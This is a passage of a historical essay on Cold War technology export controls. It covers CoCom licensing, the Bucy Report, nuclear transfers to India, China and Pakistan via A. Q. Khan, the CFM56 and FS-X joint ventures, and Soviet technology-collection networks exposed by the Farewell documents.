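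CoCom rarely refused requests for exceptions to the embargo, rejecting 12 of 1,380 in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. These figures may make the committee look more permissive than it was, because governments had good reason not to submit requests they expected it to reject. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 sales refused in 1977, yet it also made close to half of all requests. American companies led the world in computers, which accounted for more than half of the value of approved exceptions in most years.

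This double role irritated the allies. CoCom's rules called for an answer within 18 days, with extensions, but American agencies often took much longer. The agencies also required allied companies to get American permission before re-exporting products of American origin. Some European officials suspected that the delays were meant to help American firms. American executives believed that French, West German and Japanese companies evaded the rules, though their evidence was mostly anecdotal. The GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1979 report by Congress's auditors, found that the allies were unhappy with the slow decisions and with what they saw as American inflexibility about what to control.

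A country that refused an export licence on its own could lose the sale to a foreign firm. In July 1978, for example, President Jimmy Carter denied the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to supply a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. Carter reversed the policy the following April, but the contract eventually went to a French firm.

In the most disputed licence of the period, the Nixon administration allowed the American company Bryant in 1972 to sell the Soviet Union its Centalign-B grinding machines, which finish the parts of miniature ball bearings very precisely. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, a column on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, says Soviet buyers imported 164 of the machines and calls such bearings essential to the guidance of long-range missiles. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says more cautiously that the machines likely allowed the Soviet Union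 to improve its missile guidance.

It is hard to tell how much the machines helped. The Soviet Union already had intercontinental missiles with working guidance systems in 1972, so the machines could have made the missiles more accurate but did not make them possible. A firm answer would require knowing which bearings went into which missiles, and whether Soviet factories could have made equally good ones or bought similar machines elsewhere. Critics of the sale had a stronger argument about the type of export, because civilian instruments also need miniature bearings and the seller has little control over what a grinder makes once it is in a foreign factory.

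The Kama River truck plant, about 900 kilometres east of Moscow, raised the same problem on a larger scale. Western companies, including American ones, helped equip the plant, which American officials regarded as non-strategic. When Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, some units used Kama River trucks. Members of Congress who distrusted détente were outraged and publicised the case as proof that Western trade was helping the Soviet military.

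The invasion can hardly have depended on the plant, since the Soviet army had plenty of trucks before it opened. But no end-use condition could have dealt well with the risk of military use, because the same trucks could carry grain or soldiers and the Soviet state controlled both the factory and the army. Officials could have refused to help build the plant, or accepted that some of its trucks would go to the army.

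### The Bucy Report

In the mid-1970s the Defense Department asked a task force of outside experts and officials to examine technology exports. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the electronics company Texas Instruments, chaired it. Its subcommittees covered airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as computer chips, and their members included senior people from Boeing, General Electric and Intel. The task force's report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy Report.

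The task force concluded that government officials spent most of their time on products, when the greater danger was the transfer of design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things". A country that has learned to make a product can also improve it and use the same skills elsewhere, and the seller cannot take the knowledge back.

The report recommended concentrating on exports that carried this knowledge: detailed instruction in design and manufacturing, products that came with advanced operating or maintenance information, and "keystone" equipment. A keystone machine is the one special item that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. Bryant's grinders were a good example, if the company's critics were right.

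The subcommittees ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well each worked. The most effective was a turnkey factory, which the supplier builds, equips and hands over ready to run.

| Rank | Way of transferring technology | Ratings across the four industries |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Turnkey factories; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact | High in all four |
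| 5–12 | Training in high-technology areas; processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and data; consulting; licences with know-how; documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits | Mixed, generally falling down the list |
| 13–17 | Licences without know-how; product sales without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits | Low in all four |

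The order follows how actively the supplier takes part. In a joint venture or a teaching programme, the customer asks a question, tries the answer, runs into a new difficulty and asks again, often for several years. The customer can get very few of those answers from a brochure or a finished product. The name of a deal can therefore be misleading. A licence ranks second if it comes with years of teaching, but thirteenth if it only gives permission to use a patent.

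The task force based the ranking on judgement and admitted that it was somewhat arbitrary, although the four subcommittees agreed closely. It thought that reverse engineering, or working out how to make a product by taking it apart, rarely revealed current manufacturing methods. But Soviet engineers copied the Nene from finished engines and had it in quantity production within about two years of the first deliveries. They had trouble with the turbine blades, as the task force would have predicted, but this only slowed them down.

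An active transfer also needs a capable recipient, with a clear goal, skilled people and suppliers of parts and equipment. The task force believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all of these. Later historians have rated Soviet factories' ability to master and spread foreign technology much lower. If they are right, the task force overestimated how much the Soviet Union would learn from a turnkey plant.

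### Protecting a lead

The task force saw export controls as a way to protect lead time, the number of years by which the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union. It did not expect them to keep technology from the Soviets permanently. To judge a proposed export, officials would compare American practice with what the buyer's factories could already do and how fast they were improving.

Most technical progress is evolutionary, made up of small improvements that come with practice. If the buyer and seller are on the same technical path, the gap between them tends to close even without exports, because the follower learns from its own work and from what is generally known. Selling slightly better technology therefore gives away little that the buyer would not soon have had. Officials could approve such a sale unless the technology was so far ahead of the buyer's own practice that it amounted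 to a leap.

A revolutionary advance departs from current practice and raises a country's technology to a level that years of small improvements might not reach. The task force seems to have had in mind changes like the move from separate transistors to integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip. Such an advance is easier to protect because few people understand it at first, and those few know it is valuable. The task force wanted the government to deny the key elements of these advances to every country outside CoCom, and to some inside it. It also wanted continued spending on research, since controls can only protect an existing lead.

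This is a sensible way to decide where controls will do the most good, but it is difficult to apply. Officials would have to recognise a revolutionary advance while it was still new and judge how quickly the Soviet Union could develop it without Western exports. American leaders had already misjudged Soviet progress on the atomic bomb.

The report harshly criticised end-use statements, in which a buyer promises to use an item only for civil purposes. It recommended that officials judge products by what they could do and stop relying on such promises when the export was know-how or manufacturing equipment. Sellers of large computers sometimes had to keep staff at the Soviet site and submit monthly accounts of how the customer used the machine. But a company had little reason to report misuse by a good customer, and its employees had no diplomatic protection if they reported it.

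The task force also proposed withholding further know-how from any CoCom country that let key technology reach communist countries. Neutral countries would receive only what the United States was willing to give communist countries directly. Both proposals would have strained relations with governments whose cooperation was voluntary, although the task force called CoCom's agreement vital.

Most commercial products would become easier to export in return for tighter control of know-how. The Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 licence requests a day, 20 to 25 of them for communist countries. The task force suggested answering 90 per cent of all requests within ten days so that officials could study the few dangerous ones properly. Many of its members worked for companies that would have benefited from faster approvals, which is a reason to read this advice with some care. But these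 companies would also have faced tighter limits on licensing their know-how and on joint ventures, from which some of their competitors were making money.

### The critical technologies list

The task force had studied only four industries, and it left the Defense Department to identify the technologies that needed protection. In the late 1970s the department drew up the Military Critical Technologies List, which covered fifteen broad areas. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, these areas included computer networking, software, sensors, advanced optics and underwater systems.

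The main objection to the list is that it had no natural limit. A list of products can separate missiles from tractors, but know-how is harder to divide because making either one takes metalworking, electronics and quality control. A civilian factory that gets better at any of these may be more useful to the army later, so an official who asks whether some piece of know-how could help a hostile military will nearly always find that it could. Leaving something off the list was also politically risky, since Congress was likely to notice if it later turned up in a Soviet weapon, whereas few people would notice a lost civilian sale.

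The report's own reasoning encouraged this expansion. The task force rated product sales alone as a poor way to transfer technology, but it warned that even commercial computers trained Soviet programmers and managers in skills they could put to military use. It gave this warning to show that inspections could not prevent every kind of harm, and it still wanted most products decontrolled. But others could use the same warning to argue for controlling almost any computer.

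Following the report more strictly would have meant keeping the list short, limiting it to revolutionary advances and keystone equipment, and regularly removing items as other countries caught up. The Defense Department accepted the case for controlling know-how more readily than the case for lifting controls on products. In the 1980s it still insisted on controls for personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

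## Nuclear exports and joint ventures with partners, 1953–1989

Governments used embargoes to keep technology from rivals but shared sensitive technology with partners to win political support, sell reactors or split the cost of a new engine. They usually tried to withhold the most dangerous or valuable part, such as the plutonium from a reactor or the hottest section of a jet engine. As the Bucy Report warned, such close cooperation can transfer a great deal of know-how. Suppliers therefore had the difficult task of teaching a partner enough to make the project work but not enough to manage alone.

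### Atoms for Peace and India's 1974 test

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States and other suppliers then gave or sold research reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. Carl Robichaud, writing in the magazine Asterisk, describes the programme as an extension of American soft power.

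India received a great deal of this help. In April 1956 Canada agreed to give it a research reactor, later called CIRUS, under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid programme. Canada paid for the reactor's design, manufacture and construction supervision, and trained the staff, according to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), a summary of the agreement. India provided the site, labour and local materials. The United States supplied heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for a reactor to run on natural uranium. An American firm, Vitro International, won a contract to prepare blueprints for a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, that would separate plutonium from used fuel. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that more than 1,100 Indian scientists trained at American facilities between 1955 and 1974.

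All uranium-fuelled reactors make some plutonium. Operators who want electricity leave the fuel in for a long time, and heavier forms of plutonium build up, making the plutonium as a whole less suitable for bombs. If they take the fuel out early, it contains weapons-grade plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate. To be sure that India would not make a bomb, its suppliers needed to control the fuel or the chemical plant, or at least to count what went in and out.

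The 1956 agreement between Canada and India relied on a promise to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes and left the terms for fuel until later. By the time the two countries settled those terms, Canada had little bargaining power. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records the secret terms, which a Canadian diplomat let an American official read. India would inspect itself and count the fuel rods once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two governments would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although both sides recognised that nobody could distinguish it from plutonium made from Indian fuel in the same reactor.

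The American official said this meant that Canada had no safeguards. Three days later the diplomat explained that the Canadians had feared India would finish the reactor alone and load it with Indian fuel, and that Canada's reputation would suffer if it then failed. The president of Canada's state reactor company had first negotiated the terms with Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, without the Canadian foreign ministry's knowledge.

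In 1968 Canadian inspectors found that India had irradiated some fuel lightly enough to make weapons-grade plutonium. They estimated that India could produce up to 12 kilograms a year, according to a declassified telegram reported by Firstpost. That would be enough for about two Nagasaki-type bombs. In 1970 the United States told India that it would not accept "peaceful nuclear explosives" as a peaceful use of the reactor's plutonium. Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau also warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. India rejected this reading of the agreements. Its position was self-serving but not absurd, since the United States was itself testing nuclear explosions for jobs such as releasing natural gas from rock.

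India set off an underground nuclear explosion on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful. It surprised American officials, partly because they had given little priority to watching the Indian programme. In August 1972 US intelligence agencies had put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even", according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). On the day of the explosion, Schneider reviewed India's public statements on nuclear explosives in a State Department cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), and found that Indian officials had not been deceptive, since they had simply said that studies were under way.

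Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union replaced it as supplier but was careful to sell India only safeguarded technology. CIRUS kept running until 2010, according to the National Security Archive. Canada had already obtained better terms for a later project, the Rajasthan power station, where a 1971 agreement with the IAEA put international inspectors in charge of the safeguards.

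### The suppliers' trigger list

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, members could sell nuclear material and specialised nuclear equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. These are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in civil use. The main exporters formed the Zangger Committee in 1971 to agree which goods the rule covered, and in 1974 they published a "trigger list" of items whose sale triggers safeguards. According to the IAEA's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2000), a paper by the exporting governments, buyers outside the treaty had to promise not to use the goods for explosives, accept IAEA safeguards, and impose the same conditions if they resold the goods.

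The list did not cover technology, and France, a major exporter, had not signed the treaty. After the Indian test, Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, tried to bring France into a new group. He had little choice but to make concessions, because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes these concessions. French officials did not want to join a cartel against poorer countries or be outvoted. Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone.

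Seven countries, including the Soviet Union, met in London in April 1975. Elliott and Lodal told Kissinger in *Follow-on Nuclear Suppliers Conference* that the seven had broadly agreed on basic conditions for exports. By the end of the year they had a set of guidelines. Members of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group would sell trigger-list items only under IAEA safeguards, require physical protection for them, and show restraint in selling the means to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Their list went further than the Zangger Committee's because it included know-how, such as how to operate an enrichment plant.

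Canada also wanted "full-scope" safeguards, which would require a buyer to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. France favoured a narrower approach, in which inspectors would see only the imported plant and any material it produced. France had refused to sign the treaty and would not impose its obligations on others, and Kissinger did not want to lose French cooperation over the issue. A country could therefore buy a safeguarded reactor while secretly building a plant of its own.

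The list also left out dual-use goods, such as machine tools and electrical equipment. In 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, which supply current at the right frequency for the motors in an enrichment plant. Iraq later bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build items on the trigger list. The discovery of Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War revived the group, which had not met since 1978. In 1992 members agreed to control dual-use goods and to require full-scope safeguards.

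These rules probably made nuclear weapons slower and more expensive to build, but they do not by themselves explain why so few countries have them. Robichaud notes that the CIA listed ten potential nuclear powers soon after the Indian test, yet only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built weapons. He gives at least as much credit to alliances that protected countries that had no nuclear weapons, to the threat of sanctions or attack, and to a growing belief that the weapons were not worth having.

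### Soviet help for the Chinese bomb

The Soviet Union gave China much more than Canada gave India, and some of it was explicitly for weapons. According to Shen and Xia's *Between Aid and Restriction* (2012), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did this mainly because he needed Mao Zedong's support against rivals at home. He agreed to help with civil nuclear energy in 1954, when he was competing to succeed Stalin. In 1957 he survived an attempt to remove him, Mao promptly backed him, and within weeks the Soviet government agreed to discuss bombs and missiles.

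The civil programme included a research reactor, a cyclotron for physics experiments, uranium prospecting and places for Chinese scientists at a joint institute near Moscow. From the start, Mao intended it to lay the foundation for weapons. A Soviet team arrived at the main Chinese nuclear institute in May 1957, when the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists. By the end of 1959, according to Chinese accounts, it had 6,000 trained people. Even if that figure is too high, the teaching was too extensive for a later ban to undo.

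In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, industrial equipment for enriching uranium, the uranium gas to start it up, and sample missiles. Two trains carrying missiles and their equipment arrived that December. The Soviet army had already retired this missile, the R-2, which was an improved version of the German V-2. Soviet soldiers trained Chinese soldiers one-on-one for three months, then the Chinese ran the training themselves.

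Moscow tried to keep China a generation or more behind. Soviet bomb experts could discuss only a 1951 design, and each could lecture only on the part he had worked on. Soviet negotiators also refused to provide technical material on nuclear submarines. The experts found the limits hard to follow. Some teachers were never told what they could reveal, so they kept quiet or repeated what had already appeared in newspapers. One general asked Moscow whether he could lecture on longer-range missiles and was ordered not to answer any Chinese questions.

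The alliance began to fail in the summer of 1958. China shelled an island held by Taiwan without telling the Soviet Union, which then had to threaten the United States on China's behalf. During the fighting, China obtained an unexploded American Sidewinder, a missile that homes in on an aircraft's heat. Khrushchev asked for it, but China delayed for months and then handed it over without its heat sensor. He had expected China to share some technology in return for Soviet help, and he retaliated by withholding information on a newer Soviet missile.

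Soviet officials then found reasons not to deliver the model bomb. They asked China to build a special storeroom, complained that it was not secure enough, and approved a better one. Meanwhile the model sat under guard in sealed railway wagons. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that delivery could upset talks with the West on a nuclear test ban, and that China would not need the design for at least two years. Moscow recalled its remaining nuclear experts in the summer of 1960. The experts took important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

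The Soviet withdrawal seriously damaged China's nuclear programme. Of 30 nuclear industrial projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, only nine were complete by September 1960, and another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers had to solve many problems from scratch. But China tested a bomb in October 1964, a little over five years after Premier Zhou Enlai had told officials to plan on the work taking eight years.

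Shen and Xia argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without Soviet help. Their argument is convincing about the date, since the bomb used uranium from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou where Soviet specialists were still installing equipment in July 1960. It is less clear how much longer China would have needed on its own. A secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing later called the refusal to deliver the model a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and ended Moscow's remaining influence.

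### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany shared enrichment technology because they wanted fuel for power stations without depending on the United States, and each was developing the gas centrifuge. This is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move towards the wall. Centrifuges connected in series gradually enrich the uranium. A centrifuge plant uses far less electricity than the porous-barrier plant at Oak Ridge and is easier to hide. The same machines can make fuel for a power station or, with more stages or repeated runs, material for a bomb.

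In March 1969 ministers of the three countries agreed to set up a joint company, Urenco. Each country would build its own pilot plant, but the German one would be at Almelo in the Netherlands for political reasons, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear group. A treaty signed at Almelo the following year put a joint committee of the three governments in charge of security. The centrifuge designs were classified, and people needed clearance to see them.

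Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had trained in Europe, gained access to centrifuge secrets through a Urenco subcontractor, the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO, where he worked from May 1972 to December 1975. He had an office at Almelo by late 1974, the news site Expatica reported, and he helped to translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He then returned to Pakistan with secret blueprints and took charge of the country's enrichment programme.

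The Dutch government took years to say what had happened. Its published report stated that investigators could not conclusively establish that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it on. Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website, calls the published version heavily sanitised and says Dutch officials knew by July 1979 that he had been able to copy the 4-M, then a very advanced centrifuge. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan free so it could watch him.

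Britain had shared its own secrets with the company and had no control over Dutch subcontractors. The junior energy minister, Norman Lamont, told Parliament that the joint committee had discussed the allegations and that the Dutch were investigating (Hansard, 1979). That November the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said she had made British concern "very clear to our partners" (Hansard, 1979). Two months later Tam Dalyell, a Labour member, asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain about the breach. Thatcher replied that she had received the Dutch report in confidence and could not discuss its findings (Hansard, 1980).

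Pakistan's centrifuges are the best evidence of what Khan took. The first, the P-1, has a rotor made of four joined tubes, like the Dutch 4-M. The trade journal *Nuclear Fuel*, cited by the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, quoted an official involved in later investigations as saying that the design's "finger prints" were Dutch. Khan also knew which parts to buy and which European companies made them. In a report for Greenpeace, *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology*, Boer, van der Keur and colleagues (2004) add that former teachers and colleagues helped him, some unwittingly. Even so, Pakistan needed years of work to make the centrifuges run reliably.

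Khan, an employee of a subcontractor, gave Pakistan a start in enrichment, and the country tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran, which gave them a start in enrichment too. Around that time Dutch ministers said there were signs that Urenco technology had reached all three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

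Urenco prospered, and by the end of 2012 it had plants in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States and supplied nearly 30 per cent of the world market, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). When the French company Areva wanted to use centrifuges, the partners put their research and manufacturing into a separate joint company, the Enrichment Technology Company, under a treaty (Tractatenblad, 2005). Plant operators can buy finished centrifuges from it without learning how to make them. If the partners had separated research and manufacturing from plant operation as strictly in the 1970s, Khan would have found much less to copy at Almelo, although he would still have seen whatever FDO was designing.

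### Whether civil nuclear aid leads to weapons

Historians can trace the Indian, Chinese and Pakistani bombs to foreign technology, but most countries that received civil nuclear help never tried to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* quotes the nuclear policy expert Leonard Weiss, who thought it "legitimate to ask" whether the programme had accelerated the spread of weapons. Political scientists have since tried to answer this by comparing countries that received help with countries that did not.

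Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 in *Atomic Assistance* (2012). He found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced military threats. Civil projects train scientists and make a bomb look cheaper and more achievable, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to try to build one. On this view, even a research reactor or a training course carries some risk.

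In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig attributed the danger to a much smaller group of transfers, which he called "sensitive" assistance. He defined this as helping to design a weapon, supplying a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helping with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He found that countries that received such assistance were considerably more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but found no similar effect from ordinary civil aid. Soviet aid to China clearly fits his definition. CIRUS falls outside it because a reactor cannot separate its own plutonium, and Khan's theft does too because it was not assistance.

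The main objection to Fuhrmann's result is that governments may ask for reactors and training because they already want a bomb, as Mao did. Fuhrmann used statistical methods to allow for this, but they work only if some other factor affects how much aid a country gets without affecting its desire for weapons, and such factors are hard to find. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so the results can also change when researchers classify one or two countries differently.

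Nicholas Miller's 2017 article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons. Miller argued that these programmes provide skills useful for making weapons, but also attract the attention of intelligence agencies and leave a country dependent on foreign fuel and equipment that suppliers can cut off. Miller's and Fuhrmann's findings conflict less than they may seem to, because a country can sign many agreements without ever building a power station.

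Kroenig's narrower claim has the stronger support, partly because enrichment and reprocessing plants produce fissile material, the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. The evidence about reactors and training is too mixed to justify treating every civil project as a step towards a weapon. But the distinction between these plants and other civil assistance can fail in practice. India combined a Canadian reactor and American heavy water with its own reprocessing plant, although no single supplier had sold it a bomb programme.

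### The CFM56 engine

Aircraft companies' commercial reasons for sharing technology were at least as strong. In the early 1970s Snecma, France's state-owned engine maker, wanted to build a medium-sized engine for airliners but had little experience of selling civil engines. General Electric wanted to enter the same market, which its American rival Pratt & Whitney dominated. General Electric offered to base a joint engine on the F101, which it was developing for the US Air Force's B-1 bomber.

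The F101's core was the valuable part. In the core of a jet engine, a compressor squeezes air, a combustor burns fuel in it, and a turbine uses some of the energy from the hot gas to drive the compressor. Temperatures and pressures are highest there, and the design and materials are hardest to master. An airliner engine's large front fan and the low-pressure turbine that drives it are separate assemblies, so one company could make the core and another the parts around it.

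General Electric applied for an export licence in 1972, and the Nixon administration refused it that September. Officials objected that the engine core came from a strategic bomber, that taxpayers had paid for it, and that sharing the work would eliminate American jobs. Some also feared that the project would help Europe end American leadership in aerospace. General Electric answered that Snecma would find another way to build an engine, and that half the market was better than none.

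President Georges Pompidou took up the case himself and discussed it with Nixon at their meeting in Reykjavik in 1973. They reached a settlement that let the project go ahead. General Electric would build the cores in the United States and ship them to France as complete units, without giving Snecma the technology to design or make them. The partners would also pay a royalty of $20,000 an engine, up to $80 million, towards what the American government had spent on the F101. According to documents declassified much later, France also agreed not to seek European tariffs on American aircraft.

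General Electric and Snecma founded CFM International as equal partners in 1974. Snecma was responsible for the fan, the low-pressure turbine and several other parts. Each company paid for its own share of the work and received half of the sales revenue, so neither had to open its accounts or manufacturing methods to the other. They had to agree in detail on how their parts would fit together, but this required much less knowledge than making each other's parts.

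The engine, the CFM56, had no customers for almost five years. In 1979 airlines chose it to replace the old engines on their DC-8s. Orders for American military tankers and for a new version of the Boeing 737 followed, and it became one of the best-selling airliner engines in history. No leak of the F101 core's design through the partnership has become public. But Snecma became a much stronger company. It learned to certify an engine, support airlines and manage production for a world market, and the restrictions on the core covered none of these skills.

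The arrangement lasted because both sides benefited. France already made its own fighter engines, so it had no military need to copy this core, and Snecma would have risked its half of the income from a successful engine by trying. The Nixon administration's initial refusal would have protected the core at least as well, but left General Electric to look for another way into the market.

### The FS-X fighter

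In the mid-1980s, Japan wanted a new fighter, the FS-X, and Japanese companies hoped to design it themselves. American officials pressed Japan to buy an existing aircraft instead, partly because Japan had a large trade surplus with the United States. As a compromise, the two governments agreed in 1987 to develop a larger, heavily modified version of General Dynamics' F-16, an American fighter, with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries leading the work. The governments signed a detailed agreement in November 1988.

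Many members of Congress thought it was a bad deal. They worried about Japan much more as a commercial rival than as a military one, and feared that F-16 know-how would help Mitsubishi build airliners and compete with Boeing, as Japanese companies already competed with American makers of cars and electronics. The Commerce Department shared these concerns. The new president, George H. W. Bush, reopened the terms in early 1989 and obtained firmer promises that American companies would get about 40 per cent of the work in both development and production. The United States would also withhold some of the most sensitive software and engine technology. Congress tried to add stricter conditions that summer, but Bush vetoed them, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

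The most important item the United States withheld was the source code for the F-16's flight controls. The F-16 is deliberately unstable, which makes it more agile, and a computer must constantly adjust its control surfaces to keep it in the air. Japanese engineers could have used the code to study how General Dynamics solved this problem and adapt the solution to other aircraft. Instead, they had to write their own software. They had already experimented with similar controls on a modified training aircraft, and the FS-X flew successfully in October 1995.

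The United States had kept its software secret, but Japan gained experience that it might not have had if it had received the code. This is a common problem with withholding technology from a capable partner. Withholding works best if the partner would need many years to develop a substitute, or would give up because of the cost, which Japan was willing to pay.

The agreement also provided for technology to flow back to the United States. American companies would have free access to improvements that Japan made to American technology, and could buy access to technology that Japan had developed independently. The most interesting examples were Mitsubishi Electric's radar, which steered its beam electronically, and a method of making much of the wing from carbon fibre in a single piece. General Dynamics would build some of the wings in Texas, so its workers would learn the method by using it.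 Lockheed took over this work after it bought the company's fighter business in 1993.

The two governments often disagreed about whether a particular technology was Japanese or derived from an American one, since that decided whether the Americans had to pay. American companies also found less use for the technology than the agreement's supporters had suggested, because a company gains little from the right to receive technology if it has no product to use it in. The wing work was more useful than most of the exchange because American employees worked with the technology themselves, as the Bucy Report would have predicted.

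Japan bought 94 of the aircraft, now called the F-2, instead of the 130 it had planned, and paid several times the price of an ordinary F-16 for each. The fear of a Japanese Boeing proved exaggerated. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries flew a regional jet in 2015 but cancelled it in 2023 before delivering any. It has been more successful as a supplier to Boeing, making the carbon-fibre wings of the 787. The FS-X may have helped it win that position, but so did decades of other work on Boeing aircraft.

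### Which restrictions held

The restrictions on the CFM56 and FS-X held because General Electric and the American government kept physical possession of what they wanted to protect. The French could install an engine core without knowing how to design it, and the Japanese could build an airframe without the F-16's source code. Canada had no such control over CIRUS. Once the reactor was running, India held the fuel, the plutonium and the records, and Canada's only sanction was to stop helping after the promise had failed. American officials had the same problem when McDonnell Douglas sent machine tools to China in the 1990s.

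The partner's aims mattered just as much. France wanted a profitable engine and Japan wanted a modern fighter, and both allies could get what they wanted without breaking the rules. China wanted its own bomb more than it wanted Soviet approval, so the threat of losing aid did not change its policy. India was also prepared to lose Canadian help. If Snecma had been as determined to obtain the F101's design as Khan was to obtain the centrifuge's, shipping finished cores to France would have protected the design much less, because engineers can take a finished core apart.

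Suppliers could most easily insist on strict terms before they delivered anything, but that was also when they most wanted the deal. Khrushchev needed Mao's support in 1957, and Canada worried about its prestige. Nixon had more leverage in 1973 because he had already refused the licence once and could refuse it again. Urenco's governments had strict rules on paper and no commercial reason to share anything with Pakistan, but their security depended on every subcontractor that handled the drawings.

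## Theft, smuggling and quarrels among allies, 1980–1994

Whereas A. Q. Khan took centrifuge secrets from one subcontractor, the Soviet Union had several thousand people collecting Western technology and a central office that told them what to look for. In 1981, American officials learned in detail how this system worked from a KGB engineer's files, which reached them through France. President Ronald Reagan already wanted the allies to trade less with the Soviet Union, and the files strengthened his case.

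### How Soviet engineers ordered Western technology

The Military Industrial Commission oversaw Soviet weapons research and production. Engineers in twelve industries sent it requests for Western documents and equipment, which its staff compiled into a list. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes typical entries. Each listed the ministry that wanted the item, the item's priority, the most that collectors could spend and the agency that should obtain it. Most entries also named the company that had the item, and some named an employee. The commission allowed more than 1.25 million roubles for one American torpedo, and more than 50,000 for documents on the space shuttle's control system.

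Part of the list went to the KGB's Directorate T. *Hard Then, Harder Now* dates this unit to 1963, while Weiss, in *Duping the Soviets* (1996), dates it to 1970, when Soviet leaders strengthened their collection of foreign technology. By the mid-1980s it had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of whom worked abroad, often as science attachés or trade officials. The less famous GRU, Soviet military intelligence, probably filled two to ten times as many requests as the KGB for several of the main weapons industries. East European intelligence services also helped, partly because Western companies were less wary of Poles or Czechs than of Russians.

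Much of this work was legal. About 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents that collectors obtained each year were unclassified. Visits could also be useful. Weiss describes a group of senior Soviet computer and electronics specialists who got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and chip company to the tour, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

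The commission mostly wanted single items to study or copy. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran a separate programme of bulk buying, much of it illegal, to equip whole factories. They acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment in about ten years. American officials identified about 300 firms in more than 30 countries that helped divert goods. These firms described the goods falsely, invented customers, and shipped them through several countries to hide their destination.

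Richard Mueller, a West German trader, was one of the most successful smugglers. He worked for a fee, met his Soviet customers in Moscow and at one time had more than 75 companies. In 1983 he tried to send them seven VAX computers, which could help engineers design chips. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought the machines in the United States. Swedish and West German customs officers seized much of the shipment on its way east, but by then Mueller had already delivered equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars.

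Front companies could also recruit spies. Polamco, a Polish-owned machinery importer registered in Illinois, employed a Polish intelligence officer as a vice president. He befriended a neighbour, William Bell, a radar engineer short of money. According to a CIA assessment in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), Bell sold him more than 20 secret reports on American weapons for about $110,000. A foreign-owned firm in the United States could also buy controlled equipment and study it there without breaking the export rules.

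### The Farewell documents

Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer, evaluated the material that Directorate T collected. He volunteered to help French intelligence, which called him "Farewell", and he gave it about 4,000 documents. President François Mitterrand told Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents listed more than 200 of the directorate's officers in the West and contained more than 100 leads for identifying people they had recruited. Western governments then expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, believed that the directorate's European operations never recovered.

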